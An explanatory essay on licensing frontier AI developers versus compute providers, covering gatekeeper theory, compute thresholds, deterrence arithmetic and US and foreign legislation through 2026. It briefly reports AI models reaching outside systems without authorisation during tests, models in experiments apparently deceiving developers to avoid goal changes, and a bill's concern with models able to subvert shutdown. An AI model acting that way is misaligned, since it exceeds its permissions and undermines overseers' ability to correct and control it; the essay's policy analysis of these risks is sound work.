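# Licensing frontier AI developers or the companies that supply their computing power

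## The AI supply chain and what a licence does

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train them, because a single training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Many developers rent these chips from a compute provider, a company that supplies large-scale computing power through a cloud service or data centre.

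Since about 2023, some lawmakers and researchers have argued that a company should need a government licence for this work. In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that year that included licensing for advanced models. The usual reason, given by Smith (2024) in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, is that some models could cause harm so severe that a rule which applies only afterwards, such as liability, would come too late. A government that accepts this must still decide whether to license the developer that makes the model, the provider whose machines many developers need to make it, or both.

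### From the chip to the user

Smith's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on Microsoft's hardware. The arrangement in early 2024 was simple enough to trace in full.

Nvidia designs the chips and pays a foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the circuits. Microsoft buys the chips, usually in servers that another firm has assembled, and installs them in data centres that it owns or leases. Its cloud business then rents the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI sends its code and data over a network to run on Microsoft's machines, so no hardware changes hands. Export lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced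 AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it.

A new model starts as a set of random numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using huge quantities of data until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. OpenAI then deploys the model, again on rented machines. Someone who uses ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's terms and has no contract with Microsoft or Nvidia. Each party usually has a contract only with its neighbours in the chain. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can download them and run the model on whatever machines they have.

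Regulators in older industries have faced the same arrangement, and two general terms help in comparing these industries. The originator, here OpenAI, creates the product or activity whose risk the law is meant to control. An intermediary, here Microsoft, provides a service the originator needs to make the product or bring it to others. Nvidia is one step further back in the supply chain. It sells goods and has no continuing service to withhold after the sale, whereas Microsoft can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run.

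"The provider" may be several companies, though. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes data centres in which one party owns the building, another guards it, a third owns the servers, a fourth handles logical security and a fifth uses the computing power. A law that licenses "the provider" has to specify which of these companies it covers. There may also be no separate provider, because some developers train on in-house compute, meaning machines that they own or control.

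The case for licensing the computing provider, even though the developer makes the model, rests on physical properties of hardware that Sastry and colleagues describe. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. They are excludable because an owner can keep a user off a chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. Computing power is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and hours. These properties make hardware a good place to enforce a rule, but a regulator can learn much less from the hardware about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

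### The test for a licence

A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts. It carries conditions, and the authority can withdraw it. Several other legal duties resemble a licence, but they allow the activity to begin before an authority agrees.

Under a licence, a developer may not start a training run until an official approves it, so the run does not start if the official does nothing. Under registration, the developer notifies the authority and can go ahead even if the authority does nothing. Reporting duties work the same way, except that the developer sends information at intervals or after an incident. In an audit, an outside examiner checks compliance, usually while the work continues. If a law made the auditor's certificate a condition of starting, and gave the auditor the state's power to refuse it, the audit would be a licence. Under liability, the developer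 needs nobody's agreement to act, but pays if a court later finds it responsible for harm.

People in this debate use terms loosely, so it helps to apply the test to what a law does. Smith writes that developers would "register" with a government body, but he then describes a licensing scheme. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, but no official has to approve the report, so this is a disclosure duty, not a licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is a strong power, but the developer may continue until the Secretary notices the danger and orders a suspension.

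A harder case arose in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show new models to the government before release. The order disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be when the government can impose such controls. A developer that wants a smooth release may well treat the review as compulsory. However, the controls governed foreign access to finished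 models, and Anthropic had not needed permission to train them.

The test therefore has to name the activity that needs a licence. Smith divides the making of a frontier model into acquiring the hardware, training and deployment, and a government could require a licence at any of these stages or a single licence covering all three. If it licensed only deployment, it could still refuse a model whose training was careless. Smith objects to relying on this last stage because a foreign state could steal the weights from an insecure cluster during training, and refusing to let the developer deploy the model would then come too late.

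### Measuring a training run

Nobody proposes to license every student who trains a small model, so a licensing law needs a line between small and large. The usual one is a compute threshold: an amount of computation, or a rate of it, above which a legal duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Four numbers give the total for a training run:

**training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds**

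The third number is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a developer rents 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and runs them at 40% of peak for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

29,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵

That is about 10²⁶ FLOP. With twice as many chips, the developer would reach that total in 50 days. If the original number of chips ran at only 30% of peak, it would need about 133 days.

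California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The definition does not specify a numerical precision, so 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same share of peak speed crosses the threshold in about half the time on the same machines. A federal rule of January 2025 used the same figure. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models above that size. The government never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

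Other thresholds measure a rate. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips applies above 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of how fast a group of chips can work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s running at peak speed. At 40% of peak, those chips would need more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A rate threshold suits providers, which know what capacity they are renting out, and to whom, on any given day. A threshold on total operations suits developers, because they plan how long a run lasts and how well it uses the chips, while a provider may have to estimate both.

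A developer applies for a licence before the training run begins, so the authority has to rely on a forecast of how many operations the run will use. The law also needs a rule for runs that exceed their forecast.

Compute is a proxy for what people worry about. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms yield more capability from the same computation, and that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less computation than frontier models. A compute threshold can determine which companies must apply for a licence, but not whether the authority should grant one.

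### The law in December 2026

No country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. The United States has no federal statute requiring one, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked an earlier order that had placed testing and reporting duties on developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but developers in those states may start training without approval. The remote-access rule does require licences, but for supplying computing power to companies tied to China and certain other countries. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision in sensitive fields and notices to users, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI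 law, reshaping global regulation*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which counts as registration under the test above. China's 2023 measures on generative AI come closer to prior approval, but they cover services offered to the public, not training.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a real licence, though published accounts differ on which activity would need it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the draft as creating permits to work on "advanced" AI at all. The sponsors'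 summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports at least part of Wilkins's reading, since the bill would pause advanced development until a new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill was unlikely to pass when it was introduced. Democrats have since won both houses, but any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and the sponsors would then have to start again under a president who opposes licensing.

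### Four ways to assign the licence

A legislature that wanted to license frontier training could assign the duty in four ways. The table shows them for a training run above the threshold on rented machines.

| Design | Does the developer need a licence? | Does the provider need a licence? | May the provider supply an unlicensed developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Yes | No | The licensing law gives it no duty to check |
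| Provider only | No | Yes | Yes, since developers have no licence to show |
| Both, separately | Yes | Yes | Its own licence does not forbid it |
| Both, with linked licences | Yes | Yes | No |

The regime Smith sketches for Microsoft and OpenAI is close to the third row. Microsoft would hold a licence for its high-performance data centres, and OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model in one of them and a second licence to deploy it. The developer would therefore have to use an approved site. Linked licences also restrict the provider, which may supply large amounts of computing power only to a licensed developer.

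Separate and linked licences have different effects when a developer never applies for a licence. With separate licences, the developer can still sign a contract with Microsoft without Microsoft breaching its own licence, and the authority has to discover the unlicensed run itself. With linked licences, Microsoft would also break the law by supplying the developer, so it would have a reason to ask for the developer's licence before providing computing power. Lawyers call a private party a gatekeeper when the law makes it responsible for preventing misconduct by those who need its service. As a gatekeeper, Microsoft would have to carry out a know-your-customer check to establish who the customer is, who owns it and perhaps what it plans to do with the chips.

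All of this assumes that the developer and the provider are different companies. Google rents out computing power and also trains frontier models in its own data centres, so for those models a linked-licence law would require Google to check its own licence.

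## How to decide which party should be licensed

Licensing a developer such as OpenAI needs little justification, because it chooses what to train and profits from the result. Licensing its supplier Microsoft as well would make Microsoft answer for what OpenAI does with Microsoft's machines. Much of the theory on when that is sensible goes back to the law professor Reinier Kraakman, who asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but could prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

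Kraakman wrote about liability, but a licence condition can impose the same duty, so his reasoning also applies to the part of a linked-licence law that covers compute providers.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought it appropriate to conscript a gatekeeper:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
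2. Gatekeepers have little or no private incentive to refuse their service.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could go.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Penalties on frontier developers may work. Zittrain was writing about people who post defamatory messages online, who are hard to find and usually too poor to pay damages, and OpenAI is neither hard to find nor poor. Supporters of licensing can answer that an AI disaster might cost more than any company could pay, but a licensing law penalises the unlicensed training run, so an authority that discovers the run can act before any disaster. Penalties are more likely to fail against a start-up with few assets or a developer abroad.

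Compute providers have little private incentive to refuse service to a developer, because the developer pays them. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, contrasts auditors and lawyers, whose clients can switch to a competitor, with "enforcer-firms", large companies that regulators require to police the businesses they deal with. Facebook, for example, must monitor the developers of apps on its platform. An enforcer-firm is usually the customer of those businesses or controls their access to a market, so its threat to end the relationship is effective. A compute provider partly resembles both groups. OpenAI pays Microsoft, as a company pays its auditor, but Microsoft can also switch off machines that OpenAI would struggle to replace.

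*A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* describes gatekeepers as usually gaining nothing from the misconduct they could prevent. But a provider that rents thousands of chips to an unlicensed developer does profit from the misconduct, and its customer is unlikely to hold it to a high standard. Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, wants courts to rethink *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that blocks negligence and contract claims against gatekeepers when the company suing them shared in the wrongdoing.

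Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. A refusal achieves little if the customer can go to another supplier. Van Loo notes that in the early 1900s the New York Stock Exchange handled only a fraction of the share trades in its own city, because most deals took place in brokers' offices, in coffee houses and on the street. He adds that a company whose auditor refuses to approve a transaction can try another auditor, unless the first has to disclose what it found.

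Suppose, with invented figures, that five providers could host a large training run, and that each independently recognises and refuses an unlicensed developer 90% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a developer that asks each in turn would find a supplier about 41% of the time. If providers had to report refusals, the authority would learn of the attempt from the first provider alone in 90% of cases. Andrew Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010) argues that each gatekeeper's power to deter fraud depends on the others, and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. Cooperation between providers would not help if the developer owned its machines.

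Whether detection is affordable depends on what the provider has to detect. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who report misconduct; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A provider that refuses unlicensed customers is a bouncer. If the law required it to judge whether a customer's model was becoming dangerous, it would be a chaperone and would need specialist staff, the customer's trust and access to the customer's work.

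### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a related argument in accident law. He argued that the law should place responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because that party will take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Which party should be licensed depends on the harm to be prevented. The developer can most easily keep a model from being dangerous, since it already has the training data, code and test results. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that a compute provider cannot currently verify such details without direct access to the customer's code and data. The provider can more easily guard the data center against thieves seeking the model's weights.

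For unlicensed training, the least-cost avoider is again the developer, which only has to apply for a licence and wait. But it may not want to, and the argument assumes that the responsible party responds to the penalty. If a developer has too little money or is too far away to be deterred, responsibility has to pass to the next least-cost avoider that does respond. This supports licensing the provider as well as the developer, and Heim and colleagues likewise present their scheme as a complement to rules on developers.

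Van Loo argues that a large company can sometimes police its business partners more cheaply than an agency can, because it already deals with them, knows the trade and often has more staff. Goldman Sachs had about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had 416 to examine Goldman Sachs, Citibank and many other large banks. But he thinks this advantage is greatest for conduct closely tied to the company's dealings with its partner. A company that rents out chips is well placed to check who its customer is and how the customer uses the machines, but much less well placed to check how the model behaves.

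He also lists several ways such policing fails. Companies that share a partner may each leave the checking to the others. A partner may withhold sensitive information from a company that could become its competitor. This is a real worry for a developer that rents computing power from Google. The checking may also be for show. In one case against a health-care company, the evidence included an assurance to a telemarketer that the company's reprimands were there "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

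There is little evidence on whether enforcer-firms are cost-effective. Van Loo cites a study in which more frequent inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency cut factory pollution by about 3%, but he knows of no similar measurement for enforcer-firms. He acknowledges that his case for their cost-effectiveness is theoretical.

### Why computing power is easier to govern

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make hardware a good place to enforce a rule: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Computing power is the only ingredient of AI that they rate high on all four. They rate algorithms low for detectability and excludability, and skilled people low for quantifiability. A trained model is also hard to detect, which is a reason to intervene before it exists.

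An authority can find a compute provider's large data centres without the provider's help, but needs that help to find a training run. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres comparable to a large Microsoft site used for training GPT-4 existed in 2023, few enough for an authority to visit. A provider might still hide one underground or inside another industrial facility. Inspectors who find the building also can't tell what is running in it, so the provider has to monitor its customers' use and report it.

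Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by cutting off its network connection or power. A chip has limited capacity, so one customer's work displaces another's, whereas many people can use copies of the same algorithm at once. An inspector who counts the chips can also look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.

Concentration among computing suppliers means fewer companies to supervise. According to figures Sastry and colleagues collected up to early 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and a few large companies dominated cloud computing. A developer refused by one provider also has few others to try, which helps meet Kraakman's reliability condition.

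Detection, exclusion and measurement are all reasons to license whoever possesses the machines. When a developer has its own machines, as Google does, the authority can still inspect the building, but there is no second company that could block a training run.

### Five questions for each party

These arguments reduce to five questions that a legislature can ask of either party. The answers below apply when the developer rents its machines from a separate company.

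| Question | Frontier developer | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| What can it observe? | Its data, code, plans and test results, and the total size of the run across all sites | Who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long; little about the model |
| What can it stop? | Its own training and deployment, but not copies of weights it has published | Work on its own machines, including a run already under way |
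| Can it pay a fine? | An established developer can; a start-up or a thinly funded subsidiary may not be able to | The largest cloud companies can; a small data-centre company may not be able to |
| Can the regulator reach it? | Yes, if it has staff or assets in the country | Yes, if the data centre or the company is in the country |
| What does it gain from an unlicensed run? | The value of having the model earlier or more cheaply | Its profit on the rental, plus anything extra that the developer pays |

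The developer has better information than the computing provider, but also a stronger motive to break the rule. The provider can halt a training run that the developer wants to continue, and breaking the rule for one contract would usually put its large lawful business at risk.

Company size matters whether developers or computing suppliers are licensed. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* cites analyses suggesting that larger corporations are more visible, which makes their misconduct easier to detect, and that they have more to lose when caught. Most of today's frontier developers and cloud companies are large. The difficult cases are small developers and suppliers, and large firms that act through small ones. Van Loo describes *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that under the common law, owning a subsidiary is not enough to make a parent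 company liable for the subsidiary's pollution. A developer could likewise try to avoid liability by placing a risky training run in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the licensing law made the parent responsible.

### When a fine deters

Van Loo notes, citing the economist Gary Becker, that the law can deter chiefly through the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters if:

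**probability of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule**

In this invented example, a developer would gain $200 million by training without a licence, because its model would reach the market months earlier, and the authority detects one such run in ten. To deter the developer, the fine has to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.10, or $2 billion. The provider earns only $30 million in profit on the contract, so at the same rate of detection, a fine above $300 million would make the contract unprofitable on average.

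The company also has to be able to pay the fine. If the developer's assets come to $800 million, a fine that takes everything has an expected cost of only $80 million, and the unlicensed run is still profitable. The authority would have to detect at least one run in four before the threat of bankruptcy matched the gain. A provider with assets of $40 billion can easily pay $300 million, but a small data-centre company worth $100 million cannot, so licensing the provider does not by itself ensure that the licensed party can pay.

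Better detection reduces the fine the authority needs. If requiring providers to record and report large training runs raised detection from 10% to 40%, a $500 million fine would offset the developer's gain, and the $800 million company could pay it. The provider's records can therefore make a licence for the developer enforceable even where the provider faces only a modest fine.

The $300 million figure for the provider holds only if the developer pays the normal price, and the developer has good reason to offer more. If the provider alone faces a $400 million fine, its expected cost is $40 million, so it turns down a contract worth $30 million. If the developer then offers an extra $15 million, the provider expects to make $5 million, and the developer keeps $185 million of its gain.

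The developer could pay the provider up to $200 million extra for the machines. If the law licenses only the provider, the expected fine must therefore exceed the two companies' combined gain of $230 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $2.3 billion to rule out every such deal, unless the authority can spot the overpayment.

If both companies face fines and one discovery exposes both, the two fines together have to exceed $2.3 billion, the sum of the separate fines of $2 billion and $300 million. If the developer can pay only $800 million, the provider's share rises to $1.5 billion. A fine on a wealthy provider can thus make up for what the developer can't pay, but it has to be fifty times the provider's profit on the contract.

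The calculation omits several things that affect deterrence. Managers may fear prison or disgrace more than a fine, and withdrawing a licence ends future business as well as taking past gains. An authority may hesitate to withdraw a large cloud company's licence, since hospitals and banks also depend on its machines. Van Loo reports that studies of optimal deterrence have been inconclusive, so the calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for setting a fine.

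### When a provider refuses lawful customers

A fine of that size creates the opposite problem. Suppose a university institute wants to rent chips for a biology project. The provider would earn $300,000 from it, but cannot be sure that the institute is not a front for an unlicensed developer that is using several accounts. If the provider is liable for any mistake, however careful it was, it will refuse the institute when:

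**probability that the customer is unlawful × probability of detection × fine > profit from the customer**

With a fine of $300 million and a 10% chance of detection, supplying an unlawful customer costs the provider $30 million on average. It therefore refuses a $300,000 contract if it thinks the customer is more than 1% likely to be unlawful, even though 98 of every 100 customers with a 2% risk would be lawful. With a $1.5 billion fine, it refuses above 0.2%. On a $30 million contract, the $300 million fine would make it refuse only if it were certain that the customer was unlawful. That fine therefore barely deters a provider from knowingly breaking the rules for a large contract, but it leads the provider to turn away small customers on slight suspicion.

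Kraakman counted this kind of harm to innocent third parties against any gatekeeping duty. Having few providers makes evasion difficult, but it also means the refused institute may not find another supplier, since every provider faces the same fine. Some providers also train their own models and lose little by refusing a competitor. Van Loo warns that large firms given the power to write and enforce rules may use it to protect their market share.

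One remedy is to scale the fine to the contract. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2003) discusses a proposal by law professor John Coffee that would turn gatekeepers into insurers, but cap what they owe at a multiple of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. If all contracts last a year, a fine of twice the revenue would be $300 million on the large contract, which brings in $150 million, and $3 million on the institute's, which brings in $1.5 million. If the provider keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine equals its profit on each contract, so it has no reason to turn the institute away on a faint suspicion. But the fine on the large contract is far too small to stop the provider from accepting a developer's offer of extra money.

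Another remedy is to keep the large fine but impose it only on providers at fault. A provider that checked the customer's licence and kept a record would owe nothing if the customer had deceived it. This works only if the duty is clear. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in the context of fraud that severe penalties distort the choices of honest people more when the boundaries of the law are vague. A provider can comply with a duty to check a register of licences, but if the duty were to avoid supplying dangerous AI projects, its safest course would be to refuse anything unfamiliar.

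A fault standard can also reward ignorance, as two early internet cases in Zittrain's history show. In 1991 a court found that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a newsletter on its system because it had no reason to know the contents were defamatory. Four years later another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy had tried to screen out objectionable messages. That court accepted that Prodigy might screen less as a result, and Congress overrode the decision in 1996. A compute provider liable only for what it knew would have the same reason not to check, so the law would also have to penalise the failure to check.

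## Licensing the developer

A developer licence puts the duty on the company that knows most about the model. AI policy researchers and two senators developed the idea in 2023, the researchers in a paper and the senators in a short plan.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to get developers to follow safety standards, including voluntary certification, an authority that punishes violations, and licensing. It says that licensing makes sense only for the riskiest AI work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily all endorse every claim.

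In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. The framework set no numerical threshold, so it left unclear exactly which companies would need a licence.

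### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a country licenses both training and deployment above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP there must apply for a license before the run starts.

The application would contain a risk plan. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to train could require good security against theft, a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. The assessment would be a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. They hope researchers will find ways to predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its data, algorithm and training compute. Until then, officials can judge the developer's security and organisation from the application much better than they can judge the future model.

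They would intervene this early even without the risk of theft. Developers use new models internally and pay people to try them out, so a model may be in use long before its official deployment. Some models never go on sale, because the developer uses them to create intellectual property and sells that instead. American law already has precedents for controlling development. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

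Once training is under way, the developer tests the model. Training can take months, and developers commonly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during that time. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the law might require tests on these checkpoints, since a dangerous capability could emerge partway through training. The tests would cover what the model can do, such as help to design a biochemical weapon, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Under their definition, a capability is dangerous only if it adds significantly to the risk from what people could already do without the model.

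Testing can cause harm too. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation, in several cases during tests, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A licence could require developers to isolate their tests. A company that only rents out chips can't do this because it doesn't design the tests.

When training ends, the developer applies for permission to deploy the model. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to examine it first, with enough access, money and time, because a shallow audit would give false assurance. If the tests show that severe harm is very unlikely, even after users have found ways to improve the model, it needs no extra restrictions. Otherwise, the authority could approve it with safeguards, such as further training to refuse risky requests, or keep it off the market.

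They compare this step to the approval of medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. But in 2023 they also said that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement. Without a reliable test, an authority must either trust the developer or refuse approval on suspicion.

After approval, the developer would still have to watch for new information, repeat the risk assessment when it learns something significant, and report serious accidents. This is because users may combine the model with other software or train it further, and either can make it more capable than it was when it was tested.

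If the developer breaks the conditions, the authority can suspend or withdraw its licence, as European supervisors can with a bank's. How much this achieves depends on who has the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on machines it controls can switch the model off. In February 2023, however, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Withdrawing a licence from Meta at that point could have stopped its next model but not this one.

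### What should trigger the duty

The usual trigger for requiring a license is training compute, which a developer can estimate before the training run. But in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute is a poor way to decide which developers the law covers.

Their main example is California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which performs better when it uses more computation to answer a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computation a model uses after training.

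Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the work lost when a run fails and has to restart from a checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains a model to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, finds a fault, goes back to the checkpoint at 4 × 10²⁵ and finishes at 9.5 × 10²⁵. The finished model is below the threshold of 10²⁶, but the machines have performed 11.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it. Legislators could use either count, but they have to specify which, and two states might decide differently.

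Over time, the same threshold will cover too many companies, because cheaper computation will let those far from the frontier afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To address this, SB 1047 added a second test, under which the computation also had to cost at least $100 million.

A trigger based on measured capability would directly target the capabilities that worry people. But nobody can measure a model before it exists, so the trigger cannot determine who needs permission to start training. There is also little agreement on what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that in some experiments models seem to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but that researchers dispute whether this predicts how models will behave in ordinary use. Capability works better as a trigger once training has begun, for example to impose stricter security when a checkpoint does unexpectedly well on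 a test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. American law often regulates at the company level in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A regulator that supervises the whole company can also deal with risks not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a leak of valuable algorithms.

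Their proposal specifies which companies the law covers but not how strict the rules should be, so it allows a licence but does not require one. Anderljung and colleagues likewise note that a government could license either the activity or the company. A developer with a company licence does not have to apply for every run, but the authority cannot refuse a particular run unless the licence reserves that power.

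### Small and new developers

A spending trigger works badly for a company that spends little overall but puts nearly all of it into one large run. Suppose the law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI. A start-up rents 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days, enough for just over 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If a chip costs $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price, the bill is:

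30,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2 = $144 million

The start-up could do this six times in a year, if it had no other costs, and still stay below the threshold. A new company may also have no accounts from the previous year for the authority to examine. A large company could carry out the run through a subsidiary, unless the law counts spending across the corporate group.

The table compares the three triggers on invented cases.

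| Case | Run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Dangerous capability in tests | Company spends over $1 billion a year on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer trains a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered once tests reveal the danger | Covered |
| Large developer trains a small but dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Covered once tests reveal the danger | Covered |
| Start-up trains a dangerous model in one $144 million run | Covered | Covered once tests reveal the danger | Not covered |
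| In 2032, a bank cheaply trains a harmless customer-service model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A law could cover any developer that meets either the spending test or the compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for this, since they want to keep rules based on models in a smaller role. Using both tests would cover the start-up, and arguments over how to count operations would matter only for companies below the spending line. It would also cover the bank, unless the law raised the compute threshold over time. A cost test like the one in SB 1047 would have to change too. If rental prices fell by a third, the start-up's run would cost $96 million and fall outside that bill.

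Some drafts in Congress already distinguish developers by size. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Obernolte's House office, lists separate definitions for a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer".

### How far American measures go

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois can give an authority a good deal of information about a developer that complies, but none of them requires approval before training.

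In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems above 10²⁶ operations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A developer that refused for 100 days would owe at least $100 million, which may still be less than an early release is worth. Congress Docket lists giving Congress evidence for future regulation among the programme's purposes, and notes that the Secretary of Energy could change the 10²⁶ definition with congressional approval. Developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, though this would still give officials far more information than a published safety report.

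A draft bill from Anthropic would let a court halt a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would not require developers to get permission before they start. A court would probably take longer to act than the Secretary of Commerce.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would apply to "advanced" systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The start-up's 30,000 chips would reach that total in about ten days. The bill's pause would start at once and last at least until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that each qualifying model would need separate approval before deployment.

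Because the pause on advanced AI would end only once the new department had enough staff, a president who disliked the department could keep it understaffed, and the pause would continue.

The bill bans superintelligence outright, so no charter would allow a company to build it. The ban depends on a system's capability. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because the definition covers easily modified systems, a developer could hold a lawful charter for a model and later learn that a modest change would bring it under the ban. The department would monitor models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to subvert shutdown commands.

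Tom's Guide also describes powers to order that a system be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. If the developer refused such an order and the model ran on rented machines, the authority would need the compute provider's help.

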